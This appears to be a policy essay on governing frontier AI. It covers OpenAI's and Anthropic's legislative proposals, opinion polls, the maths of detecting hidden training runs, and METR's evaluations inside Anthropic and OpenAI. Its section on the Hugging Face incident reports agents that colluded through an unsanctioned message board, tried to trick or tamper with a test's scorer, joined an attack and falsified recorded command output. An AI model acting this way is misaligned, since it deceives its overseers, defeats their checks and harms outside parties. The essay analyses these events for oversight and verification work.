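OpenAI and Anthropic both published plans for federal law in early June 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* states that choices about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group". Anthropic (2026) calls for tests for catastrophic risks, external evaluators, ongoing disclosure and accountability to the government. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web described the bill's terms in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

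| | OpenAI's framework, June | Anthropic's framework, June | Anthropic's leaked bill, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | CAISI before release; private auditors every year | Qualified third parties | Evaluators who need no licence |
| Who can block a model | Nobody except the developer | A government agency | The government, if it shows a court an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Role of the courts | Hear claims over severe harm | Review the agency's order under general administrative law | Judge the risk before the government can block |

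OpenAI's plan gives the government the least power over a release. CAISI, the federal testing centre, would have to evaluate the most capable models, but it could only recommend changes. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Suppose five developers each release a model every two months, and CAISI has one team that needs three weeks per model. The team could evaluate 17 of the 30 models a year, and the other 13 would be released without a CAISI evaluation. Khan would rather extend the deadline for a limited time.

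Standards matter as much as the power to block. OpenAI wants CAISI to write the methods for measuring risk in collaboration with the developers, partly from measurements they supply. Khan warns that "a neutral statute sitting on industry-authored benchmarks is, in effect, an industry regime." She accepts that CAISI needs the companies' knowledge, but says it should publish its methods, have others validate them and keep the final say.

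Anthropic's June plan is much stricter. The Decoder reports that outsiders would test models for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and that an agency could stop or withdraw a model that posed unacceptable risk. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. That suspicion is a reason for legislators to examine who would pay for the tests, but it doesn't show that an agency shouldn't have the power to stop or withdraw models.

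The leaked bill would make that power harder to use. A court hearing would protect developers from officials who wanted to punish them for their politics. But a judge who had to find a risk "imminent" might be unable to stop a model whose danger was serious but a year away. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress. Critics who favour contestable rules could also object that the public learned of the bill through a leak, while a company was circulating the text among legislators in confidence.

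Congress could amend any of these schemes, hold hearings and control the agency's budget. Both OpenAI's framework and the leaked bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said its wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. State legislatures have already authorised their own rules, and California's are in force. Khan warns that if Congress cancelled those rules before federal tests existed, developers would for a time be subject to neither. During that time, the public would have only a promise of new rules in place of those its representatives had passed.

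### What the polls asked

Public opinion gives politicians a reason to act. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of adults held that view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. The margin of error is 2.9 percentage points overall but wider for each party, so the Republican majority is less certain. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found nearly the same share in February. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about regulation; its *AI W38 Topline* (2026) gives the wording of the question, and the Miami Herald reports the answers. Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI.

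| Poll | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 2,140 adults, 24–28 September 2026 | Whether AI is developing too fast, about right or too slow | 64%, 27%, 8% |
| Pew Research Center | US adults, 17–23 February 2026 | Whether AI is advancing too quickly, at about the right pace or too slowly, with "not sure" as a fourth answer | 63%, 19%, 2%, 16% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,330 adult citizens, February–March 2026 | Whether government regulation of AI so far is too little, too much or about right | Nearly two-thirds said too little |
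| Fox News | Voters | Who should oversee AI | Industry 28%, states 26%, Congress 24%, president 11% |

Pew's respondents could say they were not sure, and 16% did. That may partly explain why fewer of them chose "about right" than in the AP-NORC poll, though the polls were also seven months apart. The share who think AI is moving too fast barely differs between the two polls, so that finding looks reliable.

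The poll still doesn't authorise an inspection agreement. Nobody asked respondents whether 1,000 chip-hours was the right limit, whether Chinese inspectors should enter American laboratories, or what they would give up for slower development. An official could cite their other answers to support either a strict limit or a loose one. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about 8 in 10 consider it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half say the same of promoting innovation.

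A poll also doesn't put anyone in charge. In the Fox News poll, no institution had the support of even a third of voters, and 39% of AP-NORC's respondents trusted neither party to handle AI well. Answering a poll doesn't let people question an official's reasons or dismiss her later. An elected official has to answer for her decisions, but if she won on housing or taxes, she can't claim that voters chose her policy on training runs.

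Adding up preferences can also leave a minority unprotected. Cohen and Suzor discuss quadratic voting, which is meant to address this by letting people buy extra votes on issues they feel strongly about. One vote costs one credit, two cost four and ten cost a hundred. Suppose 900 people mildly favour letting inspectors read employees' private messages and buy one vote each, while 100 employees object and buy ten each. The employees win by 1,000 votes to 900. But if the other 900 care enough to buy two votes each, they win by 1,800 to 1,000. To be safe from a determined majority, the employees would need a legal right to privacy and a court to enforce it.

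### Speed, secrecy, expertise and capture

Amodei's complaint that politics moves too slowly for AI is the most serious practical objection to waiting for a mandate. But a legislature doesn't have to settle every detail before inspections begin. It could give officials a power to inspect that lapses after a year unless legislators vote to renew it. Khan finds that some rules, such as those on public safety reports and whistleblower protection, could come quickly because there are precedents for them. Measures of recursive self-improvement will take longer because nobody has agreed on how to make them, and leaving the public out would not speed up that research.

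Bogiatzis-Gibbons accepts that national security can justify a delay in telling people about surveillance of them, but he rejects hiding the existence of a whole system, partly because foreign spies are often more likely to discover it than the country's own citizens. Khan suggests a similar division for company reports, in which the public would read a version with trade secrets removed and a regulator would receive the full text to check whether the company had removed too much. Legislators could see the most sensitive findings in closed session, though voters would then have to trust the legislators to ask the right questions.

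Citizens can give inspection a mandate without being able to design a test for a frontier model, which few of them could do. Bogiatzis-Gibbons would have them decide which values matter and review what experts say about a system's effects. Experts could still steer an assembly by choosing what it hears, so he suggests letting members question them in an adversarial hearing. Waldron would add that explaining the matter is part of an expert's job, just as an accountant has to explain a complicated tax return. In the training-run case, citizens might decide that no agent should be able to make a noticeably more capable model without a person's approval, and engineers would work out how many chip-hours that allows.

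Democratic institutions are also open to capture. Companies lobby legislators and pay for campaigns, and an agency that needs people who understand frontier models will have to hire them from the companies it inspects. Khan recommends rules on conflicts of interest and a waiting period before staff move between the agency and the companies. Private regulators add another risk, because the companies they judge are their customers. Hadfield and Clark cite the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as cases where governments relied on others to do the checking and then failed to supervise them.

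They hope that watching five or ten regulators will be easier for a government than watching 1,000 companies. With only about five frontier developers, that advantage disappears, and Khan thinks the government could reasonably do the assessments itself. Its inspectors would not depend on a developer for their next contract. If they became too friendly with the developer anyway, a legislative committee could call them in to explain, and voters could replace the committee.

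## Would inspectors detect a breach?

Inspectors with every legal power they need can still miss a breach. They must check declared sites, find undeclared ones, and recognise forbidden activity among permitted activity. An inspector could correctly count every chip in a declared data centre and still miss a forbidden training run at an undeclared site or on the same chips.

### Checking a sample

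Inspectors seldom have time to check everything at a declared site, so they choose items at random. If *d* of a site's *N* racks of chips are in breach and an inspector opens *n* racks, her chance of finding at least one breach is

P = 1 − C(*N* − *d*, *n*) ÷ C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that every rack she opens is compliant. With 5,000 racks and 50 in breach, about 224 checks give her a 90% chance of finding at least one. Getting to 99% takes about 440.

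The number of checks she needs depends much more on the share of racks in breach than on the size of the site. At a site with 50,000 racks and 500 in breach, she would need about 229 checks for the same 90% chance. If only five of the original 5,000 racks were in breach, she would need about 1,845 checks, and if only one was, she would need 4,500.

Sampling is therefore much better at exposing widespread cheating than a single breach. If the agent's unapproved training run was one of 5,000 jobs in March, 224 random checks would find it less than 5% of the time. To find that breach, the inspector should use software to compare every scheduler entry with the permission server's records. Sampling is more useful for checks that take a lot of labour or computing, such as opening a rack or repeating a segment of training.

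The formula also assumes that the inspector recognises every breach she looks at. If she recognised only half of them, her 224 checks would give her a 68% chance of detecting a breach instead of 90%.

Daley describes the 1963 dispute over whether to allow three or seven nuclear inspections a year as a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept. Suppose a country had 50 ambiguous tremors a year and five of them were secret tests. Three random inspections would have a 28% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 55% chance. A government would still have to judge whether 28% is enough.

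### Combining several methods

Inspectors are more likely to detect a breach if they combine methods that fail for different reasons. If three independent methods detect a breach with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the chance that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.21. Together they detect it with probability 0.79, compared with 0.5 for the best single method. This improvement is the main attraction of the six layers of evidence that Baker and colleagues propose.

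Shared weaknesses lower the combined detection rate. Suppose all three methods depend on the same guards, and in one case out of five the cheater has won the guards over, so every method fails. The methods could still have average detection rates of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, but their combined rate would fall to about 0.71. If the two weaker methods caught only breaches that the strongest one also caught, the combined rate would be 0.5, and the money spent on the weaker two would not have improved detection. Methods with complementary blind spots could do better than the 0.79 expected from independent methods, so inspectors should choose new methods that catch what the existing ones miss.

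Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent", but nobody has measured how independent they would be in practice. Measuring this would require trials in which a skilled team tried to defeat several layers at once.

### When an alarm is wrong

An inspectorate that detects 79% of breaches can still be wrong most times it raises an alarm. Suppose 5% of inspected developers are in breach and the methods also raise an alarm at 5% of compliant developers. In 10,000 inspections, the results would be:

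| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In breach | 395 | 105 | 500 |
| Compliant | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 870 | 9,130 | 10,000 |

Only 395 of the 870 alarms are correct, or about 45%. False alarms outnumber real ones because there are 19 times as many compliant developers as cheating ones. If there is no alarm, the chance of a breach falls from 5% to about 1%.

Adding methods can raise the overall false-alarm rate. If any one of three methods can trigger an alarm and each has a false-alarm rate of 1.7%, the combined rate is about 5%.

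A first alarm should therefore lead to a closer look, not a penalty. If a second, independent check with the same error rates also raised an alarm, the chance of a real breach would rise to about 93%. But requiring both alarms before acting would reduce the detection rate to 62%, because some cheaters caught by the first check would pass the second. The closer look may also be inconclusive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

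### When detection deters cheating

Inspection can work without catching anyone if developers and states expect cheating to cost them more than it gains. Let *G* be the gain from cheating, *q* the chance of detection, *S* the penalty, and *k* the share of the gain that a cheater keeps after inspectors catch it. On average, cheating is worth

(1 − *q*)*G* + *q*(*kG* − *S*)

This is negative, so cheating doesn't pay, when

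*S* > *G* × ((1 − *q*) ÷ *q* + *k*)

The value of *k* depends on when inspectors detect the breach. If they stop a training run halfway, the developer has no finished model and *k* is close to 0. If they discover the run after the developer has the model, *k* is close to 1. At a detection rate of 79%, the penalty has to exceed 27% of the gain in the first case and 127% in the second. At a rate of 40%, the figures are 150% and 250%.

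The penalty also has to be credible. Governments that know most first alarms are false may hesitate even when an alarm is right. If inspectors detected 79% of breaches, governments punished only half of those, and the cheater kept its gain, the penalty would have to exceed about 2.5 times the gain to deter cheating. If a government believes that the winner of the AI race will stay ahead for good, perhaps no realistic penalty would be large enough. Inspectors would then have to detect a run in time for others to stop it or catch up.

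Daley asks whether a given monitoring scheme would detect a breach soon enough to be useful. That depends partly on how long a forbidden run takes.

### How long a hidden run would take

The length of a training run depends on its size and the chips available:

days = total operations ÷ (chips × useful operations per second per chip × 86,400)

A reasonable figure for useful work is 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, about 40% of the rated speed of Nvidia's H100. At that rate:

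| Chips | Run of 10²⁵ operations | Run of 10²⁶ operations | Run of 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 289 days | 7.9 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |

If inspectors had a 10% chance each month of finding a hidden site, they would have about a 64% chance of finding it during a 289-day training run, but only about a 10% chance during a 29-day run. They would then have to confirm the finding, and governments would have to respond. If that took two months, a 29-day run would finish even if inspectors found the site on the first day.

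In practice, the monthly chance of detection would be higher for the larger site, because it needs more buildings, staff and electricity. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that 16 H100s draw about 26 kilowatts including cooling. At that rate, 10,000 chips draw about 16 megawatts and 100,000 draw about 160, so using more chips to finish sooner would also make a cheater easier to detect.

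Parshall calculates that a run of 10²⁷ operations would take about 20,000 H100s two years, which implies nearly twice the speed per chip that the table assumes. At the table's speed, the same run would need about 40,000 chips. The chip efficiency an agreement assumes can therefore halve or double the size of the hidden site inspectors should look for.

### Compute thresholds after Anthropic's statement

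Many proposals rely on compute thresholds, which apply a rule to any model whose training used more than a set number of operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China, would use such thresholds to limit training and would track AI chips to verify compliance. The paper describes the plan as technically sufficient if states adopted it immediately, but says new development methods could weaken it.

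Anthropic has since given a reason to take that warning seriously. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, some with considerably less. These models include some that advanced the frontier. McCandlish attributed many recent gains to better algorithms, and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms.

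The United Nations paper on verification argued that compute was a good point of control partly because frontier AI would need more and more of it. Training compute had doubled about every six months for a decade. Compute is still necessary and harder to hide than data, but a fixed compute limit now covers fewer of the models it was meant for.

McCandlish concluded that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone can miss capable models, and he said that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has therefore recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, the level the European Union's AI Act uses to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors and expects the lower threshold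 to cover more of its own models, so the proposal doesn't obviously serve its interests.

Lowering the compute threshold is easier for a domestic law than for a treaty. A law can use the threshold to decide which models need testing and rely on developers to report how much compute they used. A treaty that bans training runs above the threshold has to detect developers or states that don't report. Exceeding a limit of 10²⁶ operations in 289 days would take 10,000 chips, while exceeding 10²⁵ in the same time would take 1,000 chips at a site drawing about 1.6 megawatts. Keeping the limit at 10²⁶ would make violations easier to detect but leave many dangerous models legal.

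The statement alarmed some supporters of compute verification. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion, backslashN (2026) called it "really bad news" for most proposed agreements. Under one plan, developers would publish better algorithms, on the assumption that inspectors watched every cluster large enough to use them. If small clusters can use them, publication would help covert projects too.

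In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that, because of the word "most", Anthropic's strongest models could have used more compute. He guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that newer methods could reproduce it with about 10²⁶. If so, a hidden project would still need around 10,000 chips for most of a year to match that model. It would also need Anthropic's methods and presumably extra compute for failed experiments. The statement weakens the case for a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations much more than the case for tracking chips.

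### Finding undeclared data centres and chips

Two published estimates of the smallest site that inspectors could find differ by a factor of about 600, mainly because they use different methods.

| Estimate by | Method | Smallest site it should find | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Satellite images | About 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents | Smaller or disguised buildings |
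| Parshall | Measurements from the electricity grid | 16 chips with their own meter | Sites behind a larger customer's meter, or with their own power |

The satellite figure in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) does not account for deliberate concealment. Satellites recognise data centres mainly by their cooling equipment.

Parshall's method relies on the fact that AI chips, unlike most businesses, use a lot of electricity day and night. Even 16 chips use as much power as about 20 American households, so Parshall largely rules out homes. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had a similarly constant load. Inspectors could visit buildings with such a load instead of searching every office in the country.

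The Canadian utility BC Hydro has done something similar. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year at up to 4,000 sites, each using 20 to 40 kilowatts by Parshall's estimate. BC Hydro compared the electricity entering parts of its network with the amount recorded by customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. This is good evidence that a utility can find loads as small as that of 16 chips. But the growers' theft created the gap between the two figures, and a covert AI project could avoid creating one by paying for its electricity.

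A project hidden behind a larger customer's meter would be harder to find. Parshall estimates that inspectors would often need on the order of 30,000 visits a year to have a 95% chance of finding at least one site in a covert network. That is about as many as the US workplace safety agency makes. Large sites could be hidden in fewer places, since only about fifty industrial plants in the United States use enough power to conceal 20,000 chips.

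Inspectors could still catch a cheater who split a project into smaller sites, because there would be more sites to find. Ten thousand chips in groups of 16 would occupy 625 sites. If these were scattered at random among the roughly 943,000 American commercial buildings that average more than 25 kilowatts, inspectors would need about 3,500 visits for a 90% chance of finding at least one, according to the sampling formula. But a real cheater would not choose sites at random, and inspectors would have to recognise the chips when they saw them.

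All of this assumes the utility cooperates. A government could use grid data to catch a private company, but a government running its own secret project would control the data. American and Chinese inspectors would each need independent access to the other country's meters before they could rely on this method.

Counting chips gives a separate estimate. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to data cited by Koopmanschap and Barten. Of the rest, about 1.1 million are attributed to China and 3.4 million to other owners, some known and some not. Epoch AI has located only 15% of the total in specific buildings, though it looked mainly for large sites and used public sources. Governments that have inspection rights and intelligence agencies should be able to locate more.

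They would have to do much better. A registry that accounted for 99.9% of those chips would still be missing about 20,000. If the missing chips were as fast as H100s and one group controlled them all, the group could complete 10²⁶ operations in about 143 days. The missing chips would more likely be scattered among many owners, some of them careless rather than dishonest, but an inspector couldn't tell that from the number missing.

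Inspecting only the leading developers would also leave out much of the world's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta together probably use less than half of it. Users of the rest include cloud services, other companies and governments. An agreement has to provide for tracking their chips, even if inspectors never examine their research.

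Koopmanschap and Barten compare this search with the tasks of keeping new chips under control and preventing violations at monitored sites. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, because a small site can be hidden in many more places than a large one. Each new chip still comes from one of a few factories, and each monitored chip can still have its own monitoring. They find that the eight proposals they reviewed focus most on monitored sites, where the problem is more tractable.

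Hidden sites are easier to find if states track all new chips, because inspectors then need to find only the chips that existed when the agreement began. Parshall aims to find a covert network within two years, after which a later project with better hardware and methods would overtake it. Starting a registry early would leave fewer old chips to find, and those chips would fall further behind newer ones each year.

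### Recognising forbidden work among permitted work

After locating the chips, inspectors still have to establish what the chips are being used for. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that this matters even for rules that don't mention compute. A developer that promises to delay using a new model internally could break that promise by running the model on unmonitored chips.

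In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every chip-hour, count the hours used for research that makes models more capable separately from the rest, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify the totals. In the paper's example, an agreement reduces the share of compute used for such research from 66% to 20%.

Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too easy to cheat for verifying a slowdown. They argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies had strong reasons to cheat, though nobody has yet tested that figure on a company. If the error is 6% of all compute, a developer that reported 20% might really be using 26%. An auditor could still be confident that the developer had made a large cut from 66%. But a developer with 100,000 chips could hide 6,000 of them within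 that error, enough to complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in 48 days, so the method could miss a single forbidden model even while confirming a broad slowdown.

The classification will cause disputes. Dean and Larsen admit that a precise definition is hard to give. They count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. That rule prevents a developer from relabelling its research as safety work, but it could limit safety research that an agreement was supposed to make time for.

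A simpler rule would forbid all training but allow inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, explains that inspectors would then only have to confirm that monitored chips ran permitted models. Checking that training stays within a limit is harder but would let some training continue. Lui warns against putting most technical and political effort into the simpler check, because governments might then be able to verify only an agreement that stops all training.

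Hardware can also make forbidden work impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting chips exchange data freely within groups of, say, 128 while sharply limiting the data that passes in and out of each group. That would leave enough capacity for users' questions and the model's answers, but too little for the large updates that chips exchange during a big training run. Inspectors could check the connections without reading any code. The limit would do little to stop small runs that fit within one group, including many jobs the size of the agent's.

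None of this equipment is ready for use between rival states. David (in Somerville) (2026) concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres operate again under monitoring, so states would give up much less by joining the treaty.

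### Which commitments are easier to verify

Inspectors can most easily detect a breach that is large, lasts a long time and takes place at a declared site. Breaches that are small or look much like permitted work are harder to detect.

| Commitment | Main evidence | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down a declared data centre | Power use, seals and visits | Low |
| Declare every chip at a known site | Random counts | Low for large shortfalls, high for a few chips |
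| Cut capability research from 66% to 20% of compute | Audited logs | Moderate |
| Run nothing above 10²⁶ operations at declared sites | Chip-hour accounts and repeated segments of training | Moderate, once the equipment withstands attack |
| Run nothing above 10²⁶ operations at undeclared sites | Chip sales, satellites, grid data and informants | High |
| Run nothing above 10²⁵ operations at undeclared sites | The same, but with less to see from outside | Very high |
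| Do only research that improves safety | Expert judgement of each project | Very high |

The ratings for undeclared sites assume that a government is helping to hide them. A company acting alone would be easier to catch, because its government could use grid data, tax records and search warrants against it.

AI Frontiers says inspectors could make it extremely difficult to conduct large unapproved runs unnoticed. This claim is therefore best supported for laboratories that inspectors can enter and whose records they can read, and it doesn't extend to laboratories they don't know about. So negotiators could start with declared sites and chip registries, then add limits on smaller runs as the registries improve.

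The promise that no agent will start a training run without approval is hard to place in the table. A job of 1,000 chip-hours performs about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, nearly 7,000 times fewer than the lower threshold. A satellite or a power meter outside the building probably couldn't distinguish it from other jobs, so inspectors would still depend on records and staff inside the company to find it.

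## What outside evaluators have learned inside AI developers

Outside evaluators have started working with company records and staff, though not to look for forbidden training runs. In 2026 METR spent eleven weeks examining research at Anthropic, and six days at OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face. These two visits are the closest practical evidence of how inspection might work.

METR had access to both companies only with their permission, whereas a treaty could give a state's inspectors a right of entry. Anthropic could refuse individual requests from METR, and it dropped one planned check. METR was also doing more evaluation than verification. It asked how fast research was going and why agents had misbehaved, not whether a company had kept a particular promise.

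### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work on new models, and published the assessment on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

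The scores covered models that Anthropic had not released. METR neither asked for nor received access to those models (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*), but it learned when each one became available to most employees. METR could therefore place unreleased models on the same timeline as the ones Anthropic sells. Someone who watches only product launches can't do that, and may not know that a stronger model is already helping to build its successor.

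METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell whether an answer is right. It is based partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent rate compared with the earlier one |
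|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. Alternative assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of them fit the data about equally well. The lower figure of 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Not everyone on the team agreed with the overall judgement.

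METR was more confident in ruling out faster growth in training compute as a cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. By that estimate, if Anthropic's rate had doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR called this attribution substantially uncertain, and thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

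In informal Slack polls, where staff voted with emoji, they said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, a much larger speedup than METR estimated. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but they need not contradict its estimate. If AI makes 55% of a project's work 12 times faster and the rest is waiting for training runs, the project takes 0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12, or about half, of the original time.

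METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR also listed ways it could be wrong. An unusually slow period before late 2025 would make the later speed-up look larger than it was, and the benchmarks have few hard questions left. It is also uncertain how far gains on gradable tasks carry over to open-ended work.

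Perhaps the most useful thing METR could do was compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI sped up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and although it thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

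METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but METR thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published that opinion 16 weeks after that date. At 1.9 times the old pace, 16 weeks bring as much progress as about 30 weeks did before, so a warning this late may describe a model the company has already replaced.

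### What Anthropic redacted

METR controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR could therefore publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and report that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. A table in the assessment lists what METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

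The benchmark analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR settled on about 2. Readers can't see much of the other evidence METR weighed in choosing that figure, and METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. The reason for the redactions is plausible, since a detailed account of how a company doubled its rate of progress would help competitors, and people who fear a race should not want Anthropic to publish one. But Anthropic decided which details qualified, and a company in its position could use the same reason to remove something embarrassing. METR's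 right to report important redactions limits this risk, because readers at least know where evidence is missing.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) sets a higher standard for evaluators, which is to produce evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views, six weeks before the assessment came out. She thinks it is too early to talk about verification because most of what companies say about losing control of AI is too imprecise to confirm or disprove. Publishing evidence would, in her view, let competitors copy safety methods that work, outside scientists form their own opinions, and everyone tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one.

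Her argument is strongest for evidence about safeguards, which a company can usually share without helping a rival train better models. It is harder to apply to research speed, where evidence of the danger may also show rivals how to speed up their own research. In such cases, a regulator or a second evaluator could read the unredacted assessment and report whether the conclusions follow from it. Anthropic could also release redacted details once they were too old to help a competitor.

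Publication rights have improved since METR's first tests of GPT-4 and Claude. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes those tests as informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements, in which METR had no right to share its findings outside the laboratories.

### The inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI let METR in after an incident. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days on its premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including their raw written reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff.

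These records showed that between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on a test, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators could also study the agents' motives by reading their reasoning. The most common motive was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that the agents could trick it or tamper with it. About 5% of the activity came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Most came from an internal model that OpenAI had not released, so an evaluator who tested only released models would have missed it.

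The inquiry also supports Zhao's warning about logs that agents write themselves. In more than 96 transcripts, or over 7%, agents had deliberately falsified the recorded output of a command. The cases the investigators saw were easy to notice. Agents also altered some other logs, but the investigators found no successful change to the source of the transcripts. If agents had been able to edit that source, the investigators might have reached a wrong conclusion from a record that looked complete.

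OpenAI's agreement with METR limited the inquiry to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had got into its systems, and whether its planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI also set the period covered. The investigators did not examine the agents' use of unsanctioned message boards in training from May or the continued compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July, both of which OpenAI had reported elsewhere. According to the opening of the report, reproduced by beSpacific (2026), OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the report says so. The narrow scope therefore limited what readers learned much more than the redactions did.

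Even a broader inquiry after an incident would be a poor guide to routine practice, because investigators read records from a week in which they already know something happened. The 1,300 transcripts can't show how often agents cheat in an ordinary week, or how many incidents staff stopped early. An evaluator would need to choose ordinary weeks at random. If agents misused a message board in one week out of 20, reading the records of ten random weeks would give about a 40% chance of finding a case, so finding none would be weak evidence that such misuse was rare.

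The Decoder reports that METR wants developers to log all such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. A complete log would help establish how often they occur, provided that someone outside the team responsible could check it for omissions.

### Checking Anthropic's own measures

In September 2026, Anthropic published a post on measuring the pace of AI development, covering AI-led research, oversight of agents and allocation of compute. The company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

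To confirm the 26% figure, an outsider would need a complete list of tasks, a fixed definition of "led", and records of who proposed, carried out and approved each task. People who had not seen Claude's ratings could then rate a random sample of 400 tasks, which would give an estimate with a margin of error of about four percentage points. The outsider would also need to know how Anthropic weights the tasks. If Claude led 26 one-hour tasks and people led 74 ten-hour tasks, Claude would have led 26% of the tasks, but those tasks would account for only 3.4% of the hours.

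To check any figure for oversight, such as the share of agents' sessions that a monitor reviews, an outside evaluator also needs a complete list of sessions from a system that the agents can't edit. Even 99% coverage of a million sessions leaves 10,000 unreviewed. The evaluator would then have to test whether the monitor works, for instance by staging breaches.

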